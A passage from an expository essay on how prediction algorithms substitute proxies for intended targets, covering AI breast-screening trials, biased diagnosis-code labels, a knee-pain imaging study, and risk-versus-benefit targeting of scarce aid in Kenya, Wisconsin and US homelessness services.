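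Less encouragingly, the largest increase was in grade I invasive cancers, whose cells look the least abnormal, from 67 to 100. Earlier diagnosis is least likely to matter for these cancers. The number of cancers at stage 2 or above was also about the same, at 73 with AI and 76 without. This is unsurprising at a first screening, because finding tumours early should reduce advanced cancers in later rounds.

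About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade and none were low-grade. Hernström and colleagues find this reassuring because high-grade in situ cancers are more likely to become invasive. But the Dutch model suggests the reassurance is limited. It estimates that, with 25 years of follow-up, 17.5% of high-grade in situ cancers are overdiagnosed, compared with 23.6% of low-grade ones.

The interval cancers point towards a benefit from AI. With AI, fewer were invasive (75 against 89 without it), fewer were larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) and fewer were of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). However, the numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive.

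Finding the extra cancers probably helped some women a great deal and led others to have treatment they did not need. The trial cannot show how many lives the software saved, if any, because it followed women for two years, and most of the deaths that screening prevents would have come much later. If the AI group has fewer advanced cancers in future screening rounds, early detection is doing some good. If its total number of cancers stays higher for many years, more of the extra cancers were harmless. But this comparison will work only if the other group continues without AI, since otherwise the software will find that group's harmless cancers too.

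### The case for counting cancers

Developers can't train software on the question women care about, because no record shows what would have happened to a treated cancer if doctors had left it alone. Biopsy results are available within weeks, but evidence about deaths can take decades. Dibden and colleagues note that screening prevents deaths 10 to 25 years after diagnosis, and the women in their own study had a kind of mammogram that the programme no longer uses. A developer who waited that long for evidence would be evaluating a version of the software that was long obsolete.

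Screening has to find cancers before it can prevent deaths from them, and there is good evidence that screening as a whole saves lives. In the same British study, deaths from breast cancer were 28% lower among women invited to screening and 33% lower among those who attended. The researchers estimate that screening prevents one death for every 118 to 136 women who take part over 20 years. Earlier randomised trials found about 20% fewer deaths from breast cancer among women invited.

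It is less certain that finding still more early cancers would save more lives. *Breast cancer incidence, by stage at diagnosis, and mortality*, a study of 21 European countries, reports a large rise in stage I and in situ cancers, along with considerable falls in stage IV cancers and, in most countries, in deaths. Better treatment may account for some of the fall in deaths. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, by Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, reports that stage I cancers rose after mammography arrived, without a matching fall in later-stage cancers.

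For some decisions, detection is nearly the right thing to measure. A programme short of radiologists may want to know only whether software can take over part of the second reading without missing more cancers. The Swedish trial provides good evidence on that question, and the time saved is a benefit even if finding the extra cancers prevented no harm. But presenting the 29% rise in detections as a 29% increase in screening's benefit to women substitutes cancers found for harm prevented.

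Larger trials could use interval cancers and advanced cancers as a compromise, since both become known within a few years. In November 2026 England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will assess whether AI can improve early detection. If the researchers also count interval cancers, the trial's size would give it a much better chance than the Swedish one of confirming a 12% fall in them.

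### Trials of whom to screen and how often

Another group of trials uses a woman's risk of developing breast cancer to decide whether and how often to screen her. The largest to report so far is the American WISDOM trial, whose results Esserman and colleagues published in December 2025. It randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to yearly mammograms or to a schedule based on their genes, breast density, family history and other risk factors.

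| Risk group | Share of women | Recommended screening |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 2% | Mammogram and MRI scan in turn, every six months |
| Elevated | 8% | Mammogram every year |
| Average | 63% | Mammogram every two years |
| Lowest | 27% | None for now |

The lowest group consisted mainly of women in their forties. It also included some women aged 70 or over who had a low risk of breast cancer and at least a 50% chance of dying from other conditions within ten years. These older women are especially likely to be overdiagnosed, so the rule takes some account of overdiagnosis, which a biopsy label leaves out.

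The main safety measure was the number of cancers diagnosed at stage IIB or later, when survival is much worse. This count reflects harm better than a count of all cancers, because few harmless cancers would reach that stage. Over about five years there were 21 such cancers in the risk-based group and 31 in the yearly group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 50 extra late-stage cancers per 100,000 women per year. That limit was generous, since the rate in the yearly group was only 48. But the result was well within it, with a confidence interval from 40 fewer cancers to 4 more.

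The harder problem is that the two groups had similar screening, with only 8% fewer mammograms in the risk-based group. The share of participants who followed their recommendations fell from 45–60% in the early years to 20–30% later. medwireNews' *Risk-based breast cancer screening noninferior to annual mammograms* quotes an editorial by Nancy Baxter and Kelly Anne Phillips, who say this similarity "may mask any potential benefit or harm". In UCSF Health's *UCSF study finds a better way to screen for breast cancer*, Esserman says the findings "should transform clinical guidelines". The trial supports offering women a risk assessment, but it is weak evidence that those at low risk can safely skip mammograms, because many of them had mammograms anyway.

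WISDOM also gives no sign that the new schedule reduced unnecessary treatment. The researchers had hoped for fewer biopsies, but the risk-based group had 1,029 and the yearly group had 943. The number of in situ cancers was almost the same, at 56 and 59. Women seem to like the approach, though. Of the 18,031 who preferred to choose their own schedule, 89% chose the risk-based one.

Software can also estimate risk from the mammogram itself. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI picked out women who had a clear mammogram but a high predicted risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" less than a fifth as high. An earlier Dutch trial offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and halved their interval cancers. These results are promising, but MRI is more sensitive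 than mammography and may find more harmless cancers too. A high risk of cancer also doesn't guarantee a large benefit from extra screening.

WISDOM recorded only 52 late-stage cancers in total, so a few more or fewer could have changed the result. Results from MyPeBS, a European trial of risk-based screening, are due in 2027, and the researchers plan to combine them with WISDOM's data.

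## Recorded diagnoses in place of illness

Breast screening software learns from biopsies, which can add harmless cancers to the record. Medical records also omit illnesses that nobody looked for. This affects any algorithm that learns from diagnosis codes, the standard labels that staff enter after a visit, often for billing. The algorithm predicts whether a patient's record will contain a code for an illness, but the doctor wants to know whether the patient has it.

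### The steps from illness to code

An illness reaches the record only if several things happen:

1. A person becomes ill.
2. The person goes to a doctor.
3. The doctor suspects the illness and orders a test.
4. The test is positive.
5. Someone enters the right code.

Leaving aside false alarms, the chance that a person's record will contain the code is a product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

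P(code) = P(ill) × P(seeks care) × P(tested) × P(positive) × P(coded)

The doctor wants to know P(ill), but a model trained on diagnosis codes learns the whole product. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups of 10,000 have the illness. Doctors test 75% of the ill people who come to see them in group A and 50% in group B, and the groups are otherwise the same.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
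| Ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seek care (80%) | 800 | 800 |
| Tested (75% or 50%) | 600 | 400 |
| Test positive (90%) | 540 | 360 |
| Coded (90%) | 486 | 324 |

A model that uses only a person's group to predict the diagnosis code, and does so as accurately as possible, assigns a risk of 4.9% to everyone in group A and 3.2% to everyone in group B. If a clinic offers screening to people above 4%, it will invite all of group A and none of group B, although both groups are equally ill. The screening will then find more cases in group A, and a model retrained on the new records will assign that group an even higher risk.

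This model would give everyone the same score if it did not have the group as an input. But real records also contain past visits, tests and prescriptions, which partly reflect how much care a person gets. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) warns that extra inputs can make a model worse when its label is biased.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) states as a general rule that being diagnosed with a condition is a biased proxy for having it when the measurement process varies across groups. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the doctor instead wants the diagnosis a patient would get if everyone had timely and accurate tests. In the formula, that means setting every probability after P(ill) to 1.

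### Stroke in emergency records

In 2017 Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost algorithm, and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in predicting stroke diagnoses. Beer's blog post *On the Hazards of Proxies II* describes how it worked. The training data covered about 200,000 visits to a hospital's emergency room. The model used patients' demographic details and the diagnoses in their records from the previous year to predict whether they would be diagnosed with stroke in the week of the visit. It was a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, so anyone could see which inputs raised the predicted risk most.

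Some of the strongest predictors made medical sense, such as an earlier stroke or a history of cardiovascular disease. Others were accidental injury, colonoscopy and sinusitis. There is no obvious reason why a colonoscopy or sinusitis would lead to a stroke. But someone who sees a doctor about sinusitis or turns up for a colonoscopy probably uses medical care readily, and so has more chances to have a stroke diagnosed.

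The weights alone don't prove this explanation. An injury, for instance, might come from a fall by someone already unsteady. Still, a hospital that used the score to decide whom to see first could put a frequent patient ahead of someone with the same symptoms who rarely sees a doctor. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built the model to make this point and did not intend hospitals to use it.

*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) gives more direct evidence that doctors test some groups less than others. It studies emergency visits in Florida for stroke, because a missed stroke can often be identified later from what happens to the patient. Strokes were roughly twice as likely to be missed in Black patients as in others, mostly because doctors tested Black patients less often. A model trained on the first diagnosis would have learned that many of these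 patients did not have a stroke. The later evidence is better, though it presumably still misses people who never came back to a hospital.

Besides testing some groups less than others, doctors can suspect the wrong patients within a group. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors looking for heart attacks tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. The doctors seemed to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain. People in the Tom W. experiment similarly judged how likely something was by how typical it looked. An algorithm that learns from these doctors' diagnoses will tend to overlook the same atypical patients.

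### Diabetes with and without a blood test

To measure how much a diagnosis label distorts predictions, researchers need to know who actually has the condition, including people whom no doctor has checked for it. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses such data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a US government survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. The records cover 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 from 2011 to 2018.

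The survey asked people whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and it also gave everyone a blood test. The researchers could therefore train one model on diagnoses alone and another on a combined label, which counted people as diabetic if they had either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The combined label includes diagnoses because the blood test alone might miss people whose treatment is working. Both models used age, body mass index (BMI), and race or ethnicity as inputs.

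The model trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group. The error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, so at the same score they were more likely than White people to have diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think unequal access to care probably explains part of the pattern.

The error matters because doctors would use the score to decide whom to screen. Earlier research suggests that screening typically benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that underestimates risk puts some of these people below 1.5%, including some White people.

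A comparison in the same paper shows that this fault comes from the label, not the inputs. When a model used the combined label but left out race as an input, a score of 1% meant a true rate of about 0.5% for White people and about 1.6% for Asian people. Adding race corrected this. The model trained on diagnoses included race, and its scores were still wrong.

### Why the usual tests miss it

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) use examples from health care to make the general point that algorithms trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely. They describe this problem as distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect.

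Speech recognition is a useful comparison. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research that found leading systems made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers, probably because the training data included too few Black speakers. That bias is serious but easy to find, because a tester can compare each transcript with what the person said.

A tester who has only diagnosis codes can't make that comparison, because a woman with undiagnosed diabetes appears healthy in the records. The model for groups A and B would therefore pass a check of calibration by group, as the cost algorithm did on spending. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would have the same gaps.

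### Predicting pain instead of a radiologist's grade

Many medical algorithms learn from a doctor's reading of an image instead of a diagnosis code. Obermeyer (2023) says machine learning has adopted this approach "wholesale", for example with eye photographs and tissue samples. He says such algorithms learn to automate human judgment, including its errors. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2024) adds that the label may not even capture the doctor's best judgment. An algorithm trained to replace a radiologist predicts what radiologists conclude in the moment, while its designers hope to learn what those radiologists would conclude on reflection.

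In a 2021 study of knee pain, Mullainathan, Obermeyer and three colleagues tried a different label. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their knees the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from damage in the knee that the scale doesn't capture.

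The researchers used X-rays from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person also answered questions about pain in each knee, which gave a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray records from 2,877 of these people to predict the score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on the remaining 1,295.

They then measured how much of the difference in pain between groups remained among people with the same severity, judged first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

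| Groups compared | Difference in pain score | Difference at the same radiologist's grade | Difference at the same predicted pain | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

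The network's prediction explained nearly five times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. This suggests that much of the extra pain has a physical cause in the knee that radiologists' grades miss.

A network trained on pain has an advantage when the test is how well it explains pain. The researchers reduced this advantage by converting each grade into the pain score it best predicted. They also sorted the network's predictions into five bands of the same sizes as the five grades, and the network still explained pain better than the grades did. Among people who started with the same pain, those for whom the network predicted more pain were also more likely to be in severe pain at later visits.

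Another worry is that the network may have detected a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients. That would shrink the unexplained gap without revealing anything about the knee. The researchers found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did even within each racial group, which makes it less likely that race detection fully explains the result.

As a further check, the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn to associate race with pain directly. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average. The researchers credit the difference to what the network learned about knees from a diverse group of patients. That is plausible, but this experiment can't rule out that some of the difference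 came from recognising race.

The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. A report summarised by UNC School of Medicine says reducing the gap will also require attention to psychological and social factors, such as stress caused by systemic racism. The researchers say other populations need to be studied before anyone relies on their findings, and they could not tell which features of the knee the network used.

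The choice of label could affect who gets a new knee. The team counted a knee as potentially eligible for replacement if it had both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. When they measured severity by the network's prediction instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, although the total number of knees classed as severe stayed the same. The study simulated eligibility and did not observe how surgeons decide. It also doesn't show that the newly eligible patients would benefit from surgery. No trial had specifically tested whether the benefit of knee replacement depends on how the knee looks on an X-ray.

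### When to ask the patient and when to use a test

Pain is an experience, so asking people about it is the most direct way to measure it. Some people with little visible knee damage are in severe pain, while others with badly damaged knees feel almost none. A patient's report is a better target than a radiologist's grade when a doctor wants to know who is in pain, but an image is better for measuring how much cartilage a patient has lost.

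Reported pain is still a proxy. Someone who has lived with pain for years may come to expect it and rate it lower. Treatment also affects the rating. In the knee study, Black patients had about twice the odds of taking opioids. If the drugs relieved some of their pain, the reported gap was smaller than it would have been without treatment, and the labels for those knees were too mild.

The design of the knee study limits the effect of such errors. The network's only input was the X-ray, so it could learn about a patient's stress or expectations only if these correlated with something visible in the image. A new patient also can't raise the prediction by reporting more pain. A model that used income, race or past prescriptions as inputs would have had much more opportunity to learn the errors in the labels.

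A laboratory test is the better target when an illness can develop without symptoms and doctors agree on what the result means, as with diabetes. Asking people whether they have diabetes is less useful, because those with undiagnosed diabetes will usually say no. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) finds that a model trained on survey answers underestimates the risk of diabetes, especially for people without health insurance. The paper proposes modelling the link between the answer and the illness instead of assuming they are the same. This can help where nobody can collect better labels, but the corrected predictions depend on good information about that link.

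Test results also don't help much if doctors chose whom to test. The diabetes survey tested everyone, which hospitals almost never do. Obermeyer recommends training algorithms on test results, such as whether a coronary artery was blocked, but notes that 98% to 99% of patients have not had the test. If an algorithm rates an untested patient as high risk, there is no result to check the rating against.

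He suggests two ways around this. One is to look for later signs of a missed heart attack, much as Philip and Ozkaya did for stroke. The other relies on some hospital shifts testing more patients than others. If similar patients arrive on both kinds of shift, who gets tested is largely a matter of luck, so researchers can compare how the patients fare. Neither method supplies a label for every patient, but both can show whether an algorithm or a doctor is overlooking people who need a test.

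### The case for diagnosis codes

Diagnosis codes are plentiful, standardized and inexpensive to use. For some purposes they are also the right target. A hospital that wants to know how many stroke patients its wards will treat next month should predict diagnosed strokes, because the wards won't treat undiagnosed ones. Codes also work well for conditions that are hard to miss, such as a broken hip, since nearly everyone who has one seeks care and gets an X-ray.

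An algorithm can even improve on the codes it learned from. In *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes*, Yin, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 894,154 records of outpatient visits to the US Veterans Administration. The models estimated how likely each record was to receive each of 200 groups of diagnosis codes. These estimates predicted death and readmission to hospital within 90 days better than the human-assigned codes did. The researchers also reviewed a set of records and judged the models' choice of broad disease category consistently better than the human one.

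This can happen when the errors in a label are mostly random. One person picks the wrong code and another forgets to enter one, but a model trained on hundreds of thousands of records can learn which codes usually go with which kinds of patients. Part of the model's advantage may also come from its use of probabilities, which can express degrees of illness, while a code is either present or absent.

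However, everyone in this study had already attended a clinic, so the models had no records of people who never saw a doctor. The models could correct mistakes in the last step, when someone enters a code, but they could not reliably find an illness that doctors consistently failed to test for, because the records would contain few examples to learn from.

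## Risk in place of benefit when aid is scarce

A better label can help a doctor identify more accurately who is ill, but not who would benefit most from treatment. Many agencies that distribute housing, cash or tutoring rank people by a risk score, such as the chance of becoming homeless or leaving school without a diploma, and work down the list until the aid runs out. If they want to prevent as much hardship as possible, they are assuming that the people at highest risk would also benefit most from help.

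US care management programmes rely on the same assumption, while the UK liver scheme tries to estimate the benefit itself. How much the assumption matters depends on how risk and benefit are related.

### When the two rankings agree

Let Y be 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it does not. As before, Y(0) is the outcome without help and Y(1) the outcome with it. For people with recorded characteristics x, the average treatment effect is

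τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Because Y is something bad, help that works makes τ negative. It is easier to use the reduction in risk, b(x) = −τ(x), as the measure of benefit. If r(x) is the risk without help and k(x) is the share of that risk that help removes, then

b(x) = k(x) × r(x)

Ranking by risk uses only r. It gives the same order as ranking by benefit if b rises with r, so that whoever has the higher risk also has the larger benefit. There are three simple cases:

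- Help removes the same share of everyone's risk. Then k is constant and the two orders match.
- Help lowers everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points. Then it makes no difference whom the agency picks, except that people with very low risks have less to lose.
- Help removes a smaller share of the risk when the risk is high. The orders still match if k falls more slowly than r rises. For a person 1 at higher risk than a person 2, this means k₁/k₂ must be greater than r₂/r₁.

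Suppose help would cut one person's risk from 90% to 85% and another's from 50% to 25%. It would remove about 6% of the first person's risk (k₁) and half of the second's (k₂), so k₁/k₂ is 0.11. This is below r₂/r₁, which is 0.56, so ranking by benefit reverses the ranking by risk. An agency with 100 places would prevent 5 bad outcomes by helping 100 people like the first and 25 by helping 100 people like the second. To benefit the first person as much as the second, help would have to cut the first person's risk to 65%.

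Aid can easily fail to benefit the people who are worst off if it doesn't address their problems. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of business training for people who are unable to run a business.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

Haushofer and colleagues measured how hardship and benefit were related in an experiment in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, in three instalments, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages among the 653 studied. The grant equalled about three-quarters of a household's average yearly spending. Interviewers surveyed households beforehand and again 9 to 31 months after payments were scheduled to start. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and sat on its board.

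The analysis used 4,749 eligible households and 16 facts about each, such as household size and major assets, of the kind that poverty programmes already collect. One model predicted how poor a household would be without the grant, and another predicted how much the grant would change its finances. The researchers scored each household using models trained only on other households, which made them less likely to mistake chance patterns for real ones. They then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest without the grant with the half predicted to gain the most from it. Some households were in both halves.

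| Outcome | Level without the grant, poorest half | Level without the grant, largest-gain half | Extra effect in the largest-gain half, as a share of the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 31% below average | 25% above average | 51% |
| Assets | 75% below average | 58% above average | 19% |
| Income | 43% below average | 9% above average | 18% |

The levels are per person, and the effects are for whole households. The grants raised consumption 64% more in the half with the largest gains than in the poorest half. Better-off households tended to gain more, so a programme that ranks by poverty would tend to favour households that gain less.

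Household size was by far the strongest predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households were better off per person and gained more, perhaps because they could spare someone to try a riskier venture. Households headed by young or old people were more likely to be among the poorest.

Every household received the same amount, so larger households had to share their gain among more people. Total food consumption rose about twice as much in the largest-gain half as in the other half, but the two halves gained equally on a food security index, which was based on questions about things like skipped meals and works more like a per-person measure. The size of the conflict therefore depends partly on whether a programme counts gains by household or by person.

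The experiment tested a single large grant among households that were all fairly poor and followed them for less than three years. The grants also benefited neighbours. The researchers found no strong evidence that this explained the pattern, but their tests were indirect. A different kind of aid, such as health insurance, might well help the poorest most.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each middle school student that estimated the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The department based the score on more than 40 facts about the student, the school and the district, and labelled about 11% of students as high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 students.

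The predictions sorted students well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. However, the scores understated students' chances of graduating, especially for White students. Among students whose actual chance was 80%, White students scored about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached White students before non-White students who were equally likely to graduate.

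Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped anyone by comparing students just above and below the cut-offs. These students were nearly identical, so any jump in graduation rates at a cut-off was probably due to the label. Being labelled high rather than moderate risk seemed to raise a student's chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the system may have helped a good deal or not at all.

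A label has no effect until a school acts on it. The department recommended that schools look at high-risk students first, but Liu and colleagues note that it did not prescribe what to do for them or systematically record what schools did. Without these records, nobody could learn which students gained from which kinds of help.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on students' surroundings, such as the size of the school, its average maths score and incomes in the district. In a test group of about 40,000 students, they looked at the 11% each model rated most at risk.

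| | All information | Surroundings only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The full model found students at somewhat greater risk. But if help raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping 1,000 students from either list produces 50 more graduates. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the simpler list would work as well, and suggest that its students might respond better because they are closer to graduating.

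This conclusion depends on the assumption that help has the same effect on everyone who is not already very likely to graduate. The estimates showed no clear differences in effect between groups of students, but were too imprecise to rule them out. If help instead removed a tenth of each student's risk, it would produce 39 more graduates per 1,000 students on the full model's list and 32 more on the simpler list, an advantage of more than a fifth for individual prediction. If the students at highest risk respond least to help, the simpler list would produce more graduates.

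The simpler list also misses struggling students in good schools. It left about 10% of the test group out of its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that such schools have fewer students in difficulty and more staff time for each. They also warn against applying the result to places that are less segregated than Wisconsin or very different from it, such as New York City.

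### Vulnerability scores and returns to homelessness

Many US homelessness services have used a survey called the VI-SPDAT to rank people by vulnerability. It gives a point for each adverse answer, for instance about where someone sleeps, for a total score from 0 to 17, according to *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023). In Los Angeles, people who scored 8 or more used to queue for permanent housing with support services in order of their score. The city's housing authority now uses the score only to decide who is eligible, along with a revised survey that measures vulnerability more accurately, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025).

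A more accurate survey still doesn't show who would stay housed because of the help. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) considers both vulnerability and expected benefit as possible explanations of caseworkers' decisions. The researchers approximated the vulnerability score from a homelessness agency's records and compared it with estimates of each household's chance of returning to homelessness after each type of service. They point out that caseworkers have conflicting instructions. Federal guidelines often ask them to put the most vulnerable first, while the agency's funding depends on its success in getting households out of homelessness.

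Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) examined what would happen if an agency used such estimates to assign services. They predicted each household's chance of returning under each available service, then looked for the assignment that would reduce returns overall. This assignment could make the system more efficient, but a significant fraction of households would get a service that raised their own chance of returning. Some such losses are hard to avoid when the number of places is fixed, because giving an intensive service to a household that would gain a lot usually means taking it from one that would gain a little.

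Returns are an imperfect measure too. A family that stays homeless but gives up asking for help doesn't return to the system, so it may count as a success.

Some places have changed which hardship they predict. Kube (2023) describes how Allegheny County in Pennsylvania prioritizes households that are likely to end up in jail or need emergency health care, which benefits Black households more than the standard vulnerability assessments do. This may be a better measure of hardship, but the county still ranks households by risk.

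### Priority to the worst-off

A government can believe that it owes help first to the people who are worst off, even when others would gain more. The federal requirement to rank homeless people by vulnerability can be read this way. On this view, ranking people by a risk score may not substitute an easier question for the intended one, provided that the score measures hardship well.

In the simplest version of putting the worst-off first, a planner counts one success for every person helped whose hardship is above some level. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) gives this example. The best policy is then to help the people most likely to be above that level. But the planner counts a success whether or not the help works, so a job-search course that never got anyone a job would count for as much as an excellent one. Few people who want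 to put the worst-off first would accept that, because they usually want to benefit the worst-off, and that depends on whether the help works.

A less absolute version gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Haushofer and colleagues use a function W that turns a household's consumption into a measure of wellbeing and rises more slowly as consumption grows. They rank households by

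W(Y₀ + Δ) − W(Y₀)

where Y₀ is predicted consumption without the grant and Δ is the predicted gain. Suppose one person lives on $1 a day and would gain 10 cents, while another lives on $2 and would gain 30 cents. If W is the logarithm, percentage gains decide the order and the second person comes first, with 15% against 10%. If W is −1/Y, which favours the poor more strongly, the first person's gain counts for 0.091 and the second's for 0.065, so the order reverses. Both rankings use the same predictions and differ only in how much priority they give to the person who is worse off.

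In Kenya, the team asked how strong this priority would have to be for a planner forced to choose between the two halves to pick the poorest one. They measured its strength by how much the planner would value a gamble with an even chance of $0 or $100, which is worth $50 to someone who cares only about the average. The planner would pick the poorest half only if they valued the gamble at about $36 or less when judging by consumption or income, or $38 or less when judging by assets. Even a planner who valued the gamble at $33 would, if free to choose any households and judging by consumption, give 64% of the places to households outside the poorest half.

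In the 2025 journal version of the study, Haushofer and colleagues concluded that targeting poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". That is a reasonable description by the usual standards of economics, but the data can't show that such preferences are wrong. People who favour a poverty-only rule should still want to know how much gain it gives up, which the data do show.

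Another good reason for caution about ranking by benefit is that people may gain less from aid because of disadvantages society has imposed on them. In Kenya, households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults seemed to gain less from the grants. Sending money where it has the largest effect would pass over these households and widen the gap between them and others. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that such households may need longer or different support, which is better than leaving them out, but only if someone provides it.

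### When predicting risk works better than estimating benefit

The second defence of risk scores is practical. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) argues that choosing whom to help doesn't require an accurate estimate of the effect. Suppose a company wants to send an offer to everyone whose chance of buying would rise by at least 1 percentage point as a result. If the true rise for one customer is 5 points, a model that predicts 3 or 10 still leads to the right decision. A biased score can therefore lead to the right decision when an unbiased but noisy one would not.

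Effects are usually harder to estimate than outcomes. Suppose people's risks range from 20% to 80% and help removes a twentieth of each person's risk. The benefits then range only from 1 to 4 points. A model whose risk estimates are typically off by 5 points can still rank people by risk fairly well. But estimating the benefit means subtracting one uncertain risk from another. If the two errors are independent, the typical error grows to about 7 points (5 × √2), which is much larger than the differences in benefit. Ranking by risk would then be the better way to find the people who benefit most.

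Fernández-Loría and Provost compared two models using data on 13,979,592 internet users, 85% of whom an advertising platform had chosen at random to see an ad. They trained the first model on all the data to predict how much the ad changed a person's chance of becoming a customer. They trained the second only on the 15% who had not seen the ad, to predict who would become a customer without it. The second model was better at choosing the people on whom the ad worked. People who were likely to buy anyway were also easier to persuade.

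They list three conditions under which predicting outcomes can be a reasonable alternative:

1. Outcomes and effects are correlated, so that a high score tends to go with a large effect.
2. Outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, because data on one of the options are scarce or because effects are small compared with the noise.
3. The organisation uses the predictions only to rank people, for example to help the top 5%. It does not treat them as estimates of how much the help will achieve.

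The conditions also work together. When outcomes are much easier to predict, a moderate correlation with effects may be enough.

The first condition fails in the example with risks of 90% and 50%, where a more accurate risk score would send help to the wrong person more often. It also failed for consumption in Kenya, because poorer households tended to gain less. Fernández-Loría and Provost add that when firms try to keep customers, ranking them by their risk of leaving can perform poorly because contacting some of them does harm.

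The Kenyan study does support the warning about noisy estimates. When the researchers selected households using ordinary regression instead of their main method, the predicted gains were 151% larger, but the real gains were 20% smaller. An agency using regression would have greatly overestimated how much its aid would help.

An agency has to compare similar people with and without help to find out whether the first condition holds, because the accuracy of its risk score doesn't show this. Fernández-Loría and Provost point out that testing a ranking usually takes far less data than training a model of individual effects, so a modest randomised trial could show whether high-risk people gain more, even if it were too small to predict each person's gain.

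Most agencies don't have even that much evidence. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) uses ten years of data from a large US county that queues people for public housing by their predicted risk of homelessness. The records cover 2,317 people but show only what happened to each person under the decision the county made. The researchers propose adding some randomness to the queues, so that a county can learn what housing achieves while it continues to allocate it. To test this, they had to simulate the missing outcomes and assume that housing has the same effect on everyone. Randomizing seems acceptable where many people have nearly equal claims, but it is harder to justify when one person's need is plainly more urgent.

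### More places or better predictions

Even with a perfect ranking, an agency can help only as many families as it has places for. Suppose 200 of 1,000 families will lose their homes without help, the agency has 20 places, and 16 of the 20 families with the highest scores are among those 200. Perfect prediction would let the agency reach 4 more of them. Doubling the places would let it reach 14 more if 14 of the next 20 families were also among the 200. The extra places would reach more families for the money as long as they cost less than 3.5 times as much as perfect prediction.

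With 200 places, the answer could be the opposite. If the agency used its score and identified only 110 of the 200 families, perfect prediction would add 90 more families, while another 20 places might add 6.

Earlier theory captured this comparison in a prediction-access ratio, which divides the value of slightly more places by the value of slightly better prediction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues write it as

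(∂V/∂α) / (∂V/∂γ²)

V is the good the programme does under the best available targeting rule, α is the share of people it can help, and γ² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. In the simple model behind it, the ratio is very large when places are scarce. The planner compares this ratio with the ratio of costs. If a little more capacity is worth five times as much as a little more accuracy but costs only three times as much, the money should go to capacity. At the best design, the two ratios are equal, unless capacity or accuracy has already reached its limit.

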